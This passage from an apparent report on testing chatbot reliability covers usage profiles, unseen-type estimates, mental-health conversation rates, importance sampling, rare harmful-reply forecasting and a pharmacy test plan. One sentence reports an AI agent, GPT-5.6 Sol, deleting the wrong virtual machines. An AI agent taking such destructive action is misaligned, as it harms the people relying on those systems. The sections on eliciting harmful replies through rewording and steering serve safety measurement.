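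We can see why by removing one conversation from the log. Its type will be missing from the rest only if that type occurred once. The number of types seen once, divided by the number of conversations, is therefore the fraction of conversations whose type appears nowhere else in the log. The next conversation has about the same chance of being of a new type.

If a log of 1,000 conversations contains 60 types that occur once, about 6% of future conversations will belong to types that aren't in the log. If the logged types fail 0.37% of the time on average and the unseen types fail 10% of the time, as disputed charges do, the overall failure rate is 0.94 × 0.37% + 0.06 × 10% = 0.95%, more than twice the rate for logged types alone. In the worst case, where unseen types always fail, it is 6.3%.

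The estimate becomes more precise as the log grows. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of conversations in the log. The square root gives a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 conversations and 0.25 points for 100,000.

The estimate gives only the total probability of the unseen types. That 6% could consist of 60 types at 0.1% each or thousands of much rarer ones, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that the established results don't give the probability of each unseen type. A tester can use the total as the weight for the "everything else" row of the profile but can't divide it among individual types.

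### Why fixed clusters hide unseen use

K-means, the method Clio uses, puts every conversation into a cluster. If it sorts the same 1,000 conversations into 20 clusters, the smallest might contain nine. No cluster would then contain just one conversation, so the Good-Turing estimate would be 0%, even though the 60 unusual conversations are still in the log. Clio's minimum cluster size has the same effect.

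Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) explain in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging types can only increase the number of observations in each, so coarse types make coverage look better than it is.

Very fine types cause the opposite problem. If a tester treats every different wording as a separate type, nearly all types occur once and the estimate approaches 100%. The types should be only fine enough that the tester expects the system to handle all requests of one type in about the same way.

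Pal and colleagues tested how much this choice matters with data from wearable motion sensors. Describing each moment by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised the number to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. The share of use with too little data rose each time. They also grouped 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and found that about 95% belonged to codes with fewer than five admissions. These results leave out unseen types, because the experiments used the observed shares, which are zero for those types.

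A chatbot's tester can avoid hiding new types of conversation by letting the classifier answer "none of these". Before merging any types, someone reads the conversations that got this answer, sorts them into new types and counts the types that occur only once.

The tester should also remove automated traffic before making the estimate. If a script adds 1,000 copies of one prompt to the log, the estimate falls from 6% to 3%, although the real customers are as varied as before. The method assumes that future conversations come from the same mix as the log, but OpenAI's replay study found that traffic changes.

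### Reliability for a particular group of users

In November 2026 Zhao, who co-wrote HIP-LLM, argued that reliability is a property of a group of users and how they use a service, not of a model. The reading tests illustrate this. With the published scores, GPT-4o would be more reliable than Sonnet 4.5 only for users who ask BoolQ-style questions at least 97% of the time, and then by less than a percentage point. For everyone else Sonnet 4.5 is more reliable, by a margin that depends on what they ask.

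The profile shows only how often a demand, such as a billing dispute, occurs. Zhao wants a second distribution for how people word each demand, and it too is specific to one group of users.

Two groups with identical profiles can still get different service. Suppose the shop's assistant fails on 5% of clearly worded disputes and 20% of vaguely worded ones. The failure rate is then 6.5% for a group that words 90% of its disputes clearly, and 14% for a group that words only 40% clearly.

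Model-written paraphrases aren't enough to measure the risk from wording, because a tester also needs to know how often people use each wording and whether it is still the same request. A random sample of a group's real messages already contains its wordings in the right proportions. Zhao warns that adding wording as a separate risk would then count it twice.

His example of a proper reliability claim concerns a customer-support assistant that answers billing questions but can't change accounts. The company accepts a version for a particular group of customers only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, revealing private account details and falsely reporting that a dispute is resolved. A conversation can end with an answer, a referral to a person, the customer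 giving up or reaching the turn limit, and the company decides beforehand how to score each ending.

Zhao supposes that testing gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%. The estimate meets the 2.5% limit but the bound doesn't, so the company shouldn't accept the version. The assistant may still be reliable enough, but the evidence is too weak to show it.

The numbers are hypothetical, but they show how much testing such a claim needs. About 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give these figures. If the failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need about 1,400 conversations to lower the bound to 2.5%. It would need about another 1,400 for each additional group, unless it could use evidence from one group to help estimate the failure rate in another.

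Zhao offers a research agenda, and nobody has tested the whole approach on a real service. He also limits it to reliability. Attackers choose their requests to make a system fail, so their requests don't follow any fixed profile, and a low average failure rate doesn't show that a service is safe.

### Small groups and partial pooling

A company that uses a single usage profile for all its customers may not notice that it is failing a small group. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers write in Vietnamese, and the assistant fails on 10% of their requests but on 0.17% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is still 0.37%. A suite of 3,000 tests in the right proportions has 60 in Vietnamese. About six of those fail, which is easy to overlook unless someone reports results by language.

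Separate profiles for each group solve this but leave little data for small groups. If the log contains 50 conversations in Vietnamese and three are disputes, the measured share is 6%, but the confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%.

Zhao suggests partial pooling, which combines a group's own data with what the company knows about all its customers. It works like the shared prior in HIP-LLM. If disputes are 1% of all requests, and the tester gives that figure the weight of 100 imaginary conversations, the estimate for Vietnamese speakers is:

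(3 + 1) / (50 + 100) = 2.7%

With 1,000 conversations in Vietnamese, 60 of them disputes, the same calculation gives 61 / 1,100 = 5.5%, because the group's own data now outweigh the company's average. The tester can pool failure rates in the same way.

Pooling only partly resolves the objection. If Vietnamese speakers have disputes six times as often as other customers, the estimate of 2.7% is less than half the true share, and pooling again partly hides how the group differs from the majority. HIP-LLM estimates from the data how strongly to pull the groups' estimates together, so groups that clearly differ influence one another less. But with only a few groups, there is little data for estimating that strength, so it depends largely on the prior.

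Pooling can also make a group look worse. In the chemical experiment, no model failed on any chemical with a single warning, in about 20 runs each. Yet the upper limit on the failure rate for those chemicals was 7.6% for GPT-5-mini and 13.7% for the weakest model. The weakest model's limit was higher only because it had failed on other chemicals.

Running more tests for the small group reduces the need for pooling. If the shop adds 240 tests in Vietnamese to the 60 it has, the standard error of a 10% failure rate falls from 3.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Each Vietnamese test then gets a weight of 0.22 in the overall figure, because Vietnamese makes up 9.3% of the tests but still 2% of use.

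## Mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT: rare conversations with severe consequences

The shop's Vietnamese-speaking customers make up 2% of its use, so a tester can find plenty of their messages in the log. People in a mental-health emergency are a much smaller share of a chatbot's users, and a bad reply to one of them can do far more harm than a wrong delivery date. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people write to ChatGPT in such a state.

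The estimates cover possible signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning or intent, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Psychosis and mania are severe episodes in which people may lose touch with reality. Emotional reliance means attachment to ChatGPT that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per day |
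| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 250,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 1.25 million |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 750,000 |

The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, and the numbers of messages on 2.5 billion messages a day. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, reported "more than 800 million" weekly users on the day OpenAI published the estimates. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows to get three million people would count them more than once.

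For psychosis and mania, the figures imply about three such messages per affected person per week. The same calculation isn't valid for suicide, because OpenAI's user count includes only explicit indications, while its message count also includes implicit ones.

### How uncertain the estimates are

OpenAI warned that the figures might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. It compared detecting these conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

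About 100 in every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 90 genuine cases and about 1,000 others per million messages, so the share of messages it flags is about eleven times the share that show these signs.

Clinicians can read the 1,090 flagged messages and discard the false alarms. Finding the ten genuine cases that the classifier missed is much harder, because they lie among almost 999,000 unflagged messages. If the classifier catches only half of the genuine cases, an analyst who believes it catches 90% will report 56 cases instead of 100. OpenAI published neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate with its estimates, so outsiders can't calculate their margin of error.

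In 2026, OpenAI forecast a 0.02% rate of bad replies about mental health for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is twice the 2025 share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, so the newer category probably covers many less severe conversations. Dividing one figure by the other would therefore not give a failure rate for emergencies.

### A test made of difficult conversations

Because these conversations are rare, OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 conversations in each area, chosen as likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The table compares the updated model with the previous GPT-5, on the test and in real traffic.

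| Area | Acceptable replies on the test, before | Acceptable replies on the test, after | Fall in bad replies on the test | Estimated fall in bad replies in real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | about 80% |

Bad replies about severe symptoms fell to about a ninth of their earlier number on the test and to about a third in real traffic. For suicide and self-harm the two measures roughly agree, but a tester couldn't have known beforehand which of the three test results would match real traffic.

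How OpenAI selected the conversations may explain part of the gap. If it picked conversations where the earlier model had failed, even that same model would probably have scored better on a second attempt, because its replies vary.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the updated model and the older GPT-4o. They found that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesired replies about severe symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. But they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so a score of 92% or 97% depends partly on whose judgement the automated grader follows.

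### What a sample drawn by usage contains

A test suite of 1,000 random ChatGPT messages would have a 61% chance of including none with signs of suicidal thoughts, and a 90% chance of including none with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's replay studies used far larger samples, but even 200,000 messages would include only about 20 showing signs of psychosis or mania. If the model handled all 20 well, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such messages would still be 14%.

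If the model replied badly to 2% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, it would give 25,000 bad replies a day, but this would add only 0.001 percentage points to its overall failure rate. About nine in ten random test suites of 10,000 messages would contain no such failure.

Williams and colleagues give a more extreme example, a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is:

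1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A developer would need a sample of about 30 million to have a 95% chance of seeing such a failure at least once. The failure is nearly 300 times rarer than the 0.003% limit that applied to OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4.

### How low a failure rate testing can demonstrate

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that it was not feasible to show by testing that life-critical software was reliable enough for its users. Aircraft designers commonly aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would still need about 340 years.

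Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They considered filling the gap with other evidence, such as the record of earlier products or the quality of the development process, but thought it could support only much more modest claims.

Language models are easier to test in bulk, since a reply takes seconds and thousands of copies can run at once. A large company could generate the 30 million replies it would need to show that a failure happens less than once in 10 million. Grading them would be harder, because a grader that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would leave people with 300 false alarms to read. The 30 million test messages would also have to resemble future use very closely, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

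A tester needs far fewer tests if they estimate separately how often such messages occur and how often the model fails on them. Suppose 0.05% of logged messages have signs of suicidal thoughts, and the model handles 150 randomly chosen ones without a failure. The upper bound on its failure rate for such messages is then 2%, so the upper bound on these failures is 0.05% × 2% = 0.001% of all messages. Establishing the same bound with messages drawn from all traffic would take 300,000 tests. Musa's extra tests for critical operations used the same principle.

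The saving depends on the 0.05% figure being accurate. It also applies only to failures in reply to this type of message, not to catastrophic failures elsewhere.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the reweighting from the shop example, generalises this idea. For n tests drawn from a distribution q that favours dangerous cases, the formula is:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × [w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)], where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

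Here p(x) is the probability of case x in real use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and h(x) is 1 if the system fails on the case and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is correct on average if q(x) is above zero for every case that occurs in real use and can make the system fail.

For example, a tester runs 10,000 tests and makes half of them messages with signs of suicidal thoughts. Each of these gets a weight of 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001, and every other message gets 0.9995 / 0.5 = 1.999. If 100 of the 5,000 suicidal messages get a bad reply and none of the others do, the estimate is:

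(100 × 0.001) / 10,000 = 0.001%

A random sample would need about 10 million messages to produce 100 such failures.

But if a single ordinary message had also failed, the estimate would have risen from 0.001% to 0.021%, because a failure on an ordinary message counts almost 2,000 times as much. Even with no failures among the 5,000 ordinary messages, the upper bound on their failure rate is 0.06%, or 60 times the 0.001% estimate. The method is efficient only when the tester already has a good idea of where the failures are.

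Software engineers had combined importance sampling with operational profiles before language models. Li, Luo and Wang (2013), in *Accelerated reliability testing approach for high-reliablity software*, raised the probabilities of critical operations in a profile and corrected for the change. They report reaching the same conclusion as with the original profile, using far fewer tests.

### Self-driving cars in dangerous simulated traffic

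The method has worked very well for testing self-driving cars. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used recordings of ordinary drivers to build a simulation of normal traffic. Every tenth of a second, each car around the self-driving one takes one of 33 actions: a lane change left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking.

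A neural network then learned when to make one of these cars do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the cars drove normally. For each step, the researchers divided the probability of the action in normal traffic by its probability in the test. They multiplied these ratios to get the weight for the whole drive. If a driver would normally cut in 0.1% of the time at a given step and the network raises this to 10%, a cut-in at that step multiplies the weight by 0.01.

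Training the network was difficult because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore trained it only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second, discarding more than 99% of the data in their main experiment.

In that experiment, each test was a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. The self-driving car crashed about once in 6 million drives in normal traffic and once in 310 in the dangerous traffic. Each crash in the dangerous traffic therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash on average. To estimate the crash rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed 190 million drives in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in dangerous traffic, about 2,100 times fewer.

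At those rates, the two samples contain about 30 and 290 crashes. The dangerous traffic needed about ten times as many crashes for the same precision because its crashes had unequal weights, and a few heavily weighted ones can dominate an estimate.

They also drove a real car among virtual cars on two test tracks, and needed 156 runs on one and 117 on the other. They calculated that normal traffic would have required over 20 million runs on each. In all these comparisons, "normal traffic" is a simulation based on recordings. The estimates match that simulation, so they are only as good as the recordings. The study varied only the other cars and the road layout, leaving out factors such as weather.

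Traffic is easier to model than conversation, even though one car choosing among 33 actions for ten seconds has more possible sequences than a 20-word message. Feng and colleagues could assume that a driver's next action depends only on the current positions and speeds of the cars. Similar situations recur often in the recordings, so they could estimate how often drivers take each action. What a distressed person writes next depends on their whole life and on everything the chatbot has written so far, and nobody has recordings from which to calculate p(x) for one particular message.

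Conversations about suicide also lack measurements that show which moments are dangerous, as distance and speed do in driving, and people don't agree on what would be equivalent to a crash.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

One way to work without the missing probabilities is to study how the worst case grows with the number of queries. Because a model may answer the same query differently each time, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 nearly always looks safe when a tester tries it once.

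The highest elicitation probability tends to increase with the number of queries. In the invented example below, the tester measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

The forecast assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the probability by the same factor, here two thirds. As powers of ten, the exponents are −6, −4, −2.67 and −1.78. Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score:

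ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method takes the ten highest scores in the test set and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. It then extends the line to rarer queries. Extreme value theory suggests that this relationship is roughly linear for many distributions.

They tried this with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could forecast from a small part of them and check the forecasts against a larger part. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

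However, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average across all the combinations of test size and deployment size, although Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

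To keep costs down, most experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, and a forecast for billions would extend a line through the same ten points much further. The test queries must also come from the same distribution as the real ones. A company could approximately meet that condition by drawing queries from its logs, but in these experiments a model wrote all the queries.

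### Estimating how often one query gets a harmful reply

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to measure elicitation probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They hold the query fixed and consider only the replies, so they don't need to know how often people ask each question. A language model calculates the probability of every word it writes, so p and q are both known exactly.

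The test distribution q comes from an unsafe copy of the model. The researchers make this copy by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Each harmful reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy is too different from the original, a few replies get huge weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The researchers therefore blend the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or let the copy write only the first few words. They search these settings for the combination that should give the most precise estimates.

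They first sampled directly to see how much single attempts miss. They gave five small open models the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT. For each request, they took the one reply produced by always picking the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
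| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be the grader's mistakes. If it wrongly marked one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would have at least one "harmful" reply from these errors alone. Olmo's low figure suggests the grader makes fewer mistakes than that. Even if every harmful reply counted for Olmo were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms could explain at most 18 percentage points of the other models' figures, assuming the grader is equally accurate on their replies.

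Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 replies while using 10 to 20 times fewer. Angell and colleagues could estimate a harm probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. If they sampled the original model directly, 500 replies would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, with 20 leading questions for each.

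The estimates depended heavily on wording. Grok-3, another language model, reworded each request 25 times in ways not meant to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording, so testing only the original would have made the request seem safe.

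To forecast the worst case on new queries, Angell and colleagues use the measured probabilities as a sample. If a share s of queries has a harm probability above some threshold, the chance of meeting at least one such query among n is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. When one query in 1,000 is that bad, there is a 99.3% chance that 5,000 queries will include at least one. Their forecasts fitted the held-out queries well, but those were mostly rewordings of requests in the test sample, so entirely new requests would be a harder check.

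The method requires access to the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outsiders with only a chat window or an API can't. Angell and colleagues tested it on single replies from models that don't reason before they answer. The method gives a probability for each query, and turning those probabilities into a failure rate for a service requires a usage log or a good model of users.

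*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no access to the weights but samples prompts from an artificial distribution instead of real use. The method turns random numbers into strings of tokens, runs a first batch, and keeps the prompts with the worst results. It then makes small changes to those prompts to get new ones that are at least as bad, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, after three rounds the remaining prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original distribution (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 30% of these produce the target behaviour, its probability is 0.03%.

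With as few as 200 replies, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write extremely long answers. But the prompts were random strings of tokens, which people don't write, and Eshra and colleagues say their probabilities don't estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

### Which rare cases a log can supply

All these methods work best when the dangerous conversations are rare but logged. At the 2025 rates, ChatGPT receives more than a million messages a day that show signs of suicidal thoughts. OpenAI could screen its traffic for these messages, replay 10,000 of them with a new model, and weight the failure rate by their share of traffic.

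The screening can still bias the result. Suppose half of these messages are explicit and half are indirect, and the model fails on 1% of the explicit ones and 10% of the indirect ones. The true failure rate is 5.5%. If the classifier finds 90% of the explicit messages but only 30% of the indirect ones, the failure rate among the messages it finds is 3.25%.

Other conversations are missing because people avoid the chatbot or hide what they mean. Someone thinking of suicide may choose a temporary chat, which OpenAI left out of its replay study, or may ask about the maximum dose of a medicine without saying why. The log then contains an ordinary dosage question, and the grader sees a correct answer. If an earlier model sent people to a helpline after their first message and many of them left, the log also contains few long conversations with people in crisis, even though a new model might keep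 them talking for hours.

Larger samples don't help here, and importance weights can't be calculated for a situation whose frequency is unknown. Testers have to learn about these situations from clinicians, helpline staff and people who have been through a crisis, and write the tests by hand. They can still try a range of frequencies to see how much the unknown frequency matters, as HIP-LLM does for uncertain profiles.

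A third group of failures was impossible before the model gained a new capability. Logs from a chatbot without tools could not have contained a case like the one in 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cleared out the wrong virtual machines. The tester has to start from the agent's permissions, list what it could delete, send, buy or publish, and try each action in a simulated environment. Until people have used the capability for a while, these tests can show that the agent is able to do damage, but not how often it will.

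## A worked test plan for a pharmacy assistant

This example combines these methods in a test plan for an imaginary pharmacy chain, and all its figures are invented. The chain's chatbot answers customers' questions about their medicines, and the company wants to test a new model before switching to it. It has a log of 100,000 requests and a budget of 2,000 tests, each with one request and one reply.

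| Attribute | Levels, with their shares of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Topic | Dosage 60%, side effects 29.9%, refills 10%, overdose 0.1% |
| Language | English 85%, Spanish 14%, Haitian Creole 1% |
| Length | Short 90%, long 10% |
| User | Adult 97%, minor 3% |

### Choosing levels from the log

The tester first reads a few hundred requests and notes whatever might affect how well the assistant answers. Tunctürk and colleagues build their types from features that predict difficulty, such as the kind of task and the evidence available. Zhao also lists the user's expertise, so a pharmacy whose staff use the assistant might want an attribute that separates staff from customers. Each extra attribute at least doubles the number of combinations, so this tester uses only four.

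The log originally listed repeat prescriptions (8.5% of requests), collection times (1%) and payment (0.5%) as separate topics. The tester merged them into "refills" because a mistake about any of them usually causes little more than a wasted trip, and because the assistant probably handles all three about equally well.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the tester also merged Spanish and Haitian Creole into "not English", and the assistant failed on 1% of Spanish requests and 10% of Haitian Creole ones. The merged level's 1.6% failure rate would hide the smaller group's problem, as the overall rate did for the shop's Vietnamese-speaking customers. Overdose requests are a tenth as common as Haitian Creole ones, but they have to stay separate from dosage requests because a bad reply could kill someone.

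A log may also lack an important level. If the pharmacy had only 1,000 requests, there would be a 37% chance that none concerned an overdose. The tester would then have to add the level after a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could do harm. Strigini and Littlewood suggest HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), in which a team asks of each function what would happen if something were missing, excessive or different from what the designers intended. For a dosage question, "excessive" leads the team to consider an overdose, and "different" might lead it to consider a toddler who has swallowed a grandparent's tablets.

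None of the 100,000 requests involves a toddler. By the rule of three, such requests make up at most about 0.003% of use, so even if the assistant failed on every one, they would add at most about 0.003 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The tester still asks a pharmacist to write some toddler tests and runs them in addition to the 2,000. Strigini and Littlewood leave hand-picked tests like these out of the reliability estimate or, as a cautious alternative, count only the ones that fail.

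### Pairwise tests in order of importance

The four attributes give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Pairwise coverage means that every pair of levels from different attributes, such as overdose and Spanish, appears in at least one test. There are 12 pairs of topic and language, and each test can contain only one of them, so the suite needs at least 12 tests. Colbourn gives the general form of this lower bound in a survey of such suites, which are called covering arrays.

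Testers who may run out of time want to cover the most important pairs first. In 2006 Bryce and Colbourn described a method that builds the suite one test at a time, weighting each pair by its importance. The finished suite covers every pair, and a tester who stops early has still run the most important tests. The method also handles tests the suite must include and combinations it should avoid.

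*Comparison of Approaches to Prioritized Test Generation for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Kruse and Schieferdecker, 2012) attaches the weights to a classification tree, a diagram that branches into attributes and then levels. The weights can represent usage, the probability of an error, or risk, which is that probability multiplied by the error's cost. For usage, the weight of a pair of levels is the product of their usage shares. In the paper's example, a cruise control that adapts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, the first three of 12 tests cover 70% of the total weight and the first six cover 92%.

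In the table below, each step adds the pharmacy test that contributes the most usage weight without repeating a pair of topic and language.

| Test | Topic | Language | Length | User | Pair weight covered so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Dosage | English | Short | Adult | 68.2% |
| 2 | Side effects | Spanish | Short | Adult | 82.6% |
| 3 | Side effects | English | Long | Adult | 90.4% |
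| 4 | Refills | English | Short | Adult | 94.9% |
| 5 | Dosage | Spanish | Long | Minor | 98.0% |
| 6 | Overdose | English | Short | Minor | 98.9% |
| 7 | Refills | Spanish | Long | Minor | 99.3% |
| 8 | Dosage | Haitian Creole | Short | Adult | 99.7% |
| 9 | Side effects | Haitian Creole | Long | Minor | 99.96% |
| 10 | Overdose | Spanish | Long | Adult | 99.98% |
| 11 | Refills | Haitian Creole | Short | Adult | over 99.99% |
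| 12 | Overdose | Haitian Creole | Short | Adult | 100% |

A tester who stopped after five tests would have covered 98% of the weight without testing an overdose message. If the tests are also weighted by risk, so that a failure about an overdose counts 1,000 times as much as any other, the first test becomes a short overdose message from an English-speaking adult.

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that a given combination of three levels is tested. For example, no test in the table has a minor writing about an overdose in Haitian Creole. One run per combination is also weak evidence about a language model, because its replies to the same prompt vary.

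With 2,000 tests, the pharmacy can run each of the 48 combinations about 41 times, so it hardly needs pairwise coverage. Adding a medicine attribute with 20 levels would raise the number of combinations to 960, and pairwise coverage might then take as few as 80 tests.

How the tester defines the attributes also changes which combinations the suite is guaranteed to cover, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the pharmacy's tester treated language and length as one attribute with six levels, the suite would need at least 24 tests instead of 12, but it would then cover every combination of topic, language and length. *M³-Test* judges a suite by the failures it exposes, because earlier work on neural networks found that higher coverage doesn't always expose more defects.

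Pairwise designs can also be used to study system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a language model. *Imperative Interference* (2026) tested a prompt with 22 removable blocks, which makes over four million possible versions. It used a pairwise set to look for pairs of blocks whose joint removal had effects that the separate removals didn't explain.

### Shares of combinations

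The weights in the table come from multiplying separate shares. This is good enough for choosing an order, but it is risky for estimating a failure rate when attributes are related, as with the shop's Spanish disputes. For example, overdose messages make up 0.1% of the log and minors send 3% of all messages, so multiplying gives 0.003%, or three overdose messages from minors. Suppose the log actually contains 20, a fifth of its 100 overdose messages. If the assistant fails on 20% of these and on 2% of the adults' overdose messages, its failure rate for overdose is 5.6%. A suite in which minors write only 3% of the overdose tests would give an estimate of 2.5%.

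The tester can avoid this by measuring shares in stages, first for the topics and then for the users within each topic. Kruse and Schieferdecker's usage trees handle sublevels this way. If 70% of the vehicles ahead are cars and 90% of those cars are limousines, limousines are 63% of all vehicles. For the pharmacy, multiplying the topic's 0.1% share by the users' 20% share within that topic gives the correct 0.02%.

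Drawing whole requests at random from each topic in the log is even simpler, because each request already has a language, length and user. This works for dosage questions, since the log has 60,000 of them, but there are only 100 overdose requests to draw from.

### Dividing 2,000 tests between the topics

If tests are allocated in proportion to use, overdose messages get two. If the assistant fails on 5% of overdose messages, two tests have only about a 10% chance of catching a failure. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 tests, since the probability that all 59 pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

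The simplest fix is to give every topic at least 59 tests and divide the rest in proportion to use. Haitian Creole also needs a minimum of 59, because its proportional share is only 20 tests. The tester shouldn't use the same 59 tests for both minimums, because then all the overdose tests would be in Haitian Creole. Giving each of the 48 combinations its own minimum of 59 would take 2,832 tests, more than the pharmacy's budget allows.

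A third method takes severity into account. Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, proposed measuring unreliability by the expected cost of failures under the operational profile. Elaine Weyuker followed in 1996 with a proposal to use failure costs in both testing and reliability assessment. For the pharmacy, the expected cost per request is:

expected cost = p₁c₁θ₁ + p₂c₂θ₂ + p₃c₃θ₃ + p₄c₄θ₄

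Here p is a topic's share of use, c is the severity of a failure and θ is the expected failure rate. Gutjahr also worked out which test distribution estimates the expected cost most precisely, using importance sampling. When the tester chooses only how many tests each topic gets, the rule is:

number of tests for a topic ∝ p × c × √(θ(1 − θ))

To see why, call the right-hand side a. With n tests of a topic, uncertainty about its failure rate adds a²/n to the variance of the estimated cost. One more test lowers that variance by about a²/n². If this reduction is larger for one topic than for another, moving a test to that topic improves the estimate. When n is proportional to a, the reductions are equal and no further move helps. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces the version of this rule without severity to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934.

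The table below uses an assumed failure rate of 1% for every topic and gives the severity of an overdose failure relative to the others. The last column is for a tester who reweights the results by use.

| Method | Dosage | Side effects | Refills | Overdose | Chance of at least one overdose failure | Standard error of the overall failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional | 1,200 | 598 | 200 | 2 | 2% | 0.22 points |
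| Minimum of 59 | 1,166 | 581 | 194 | 59 | 45% | 0.23 points |
| Severity, c = 100 | 1,092 | 544 | 182 | 182 | 84% | 0.23 points |
| Severity, c = 1,000 | 600 | 299 | 100 | 1,001 | over 99.9% | 0.31 points |

As in the shop example, testing the rare type heavily costs the overall rate little precision, even when overdose takes half the budget.

Giving half the tests to overdose requests agrees with a result in Singh (2026), *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*. Singh shows that when each rare case counts more in proportion to its rarity, equal numbers of rare and common cases should be the default, rather than proportional numbers. Overdose requests fit this case almost exactly, because they are a thousandth of use and count 1,000 times as much. By Singh's formula, equal numbers are about 250 times as efficient for estimating the total harm,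 so a proportional suite would need about 500,000 tests to match the 2,000.

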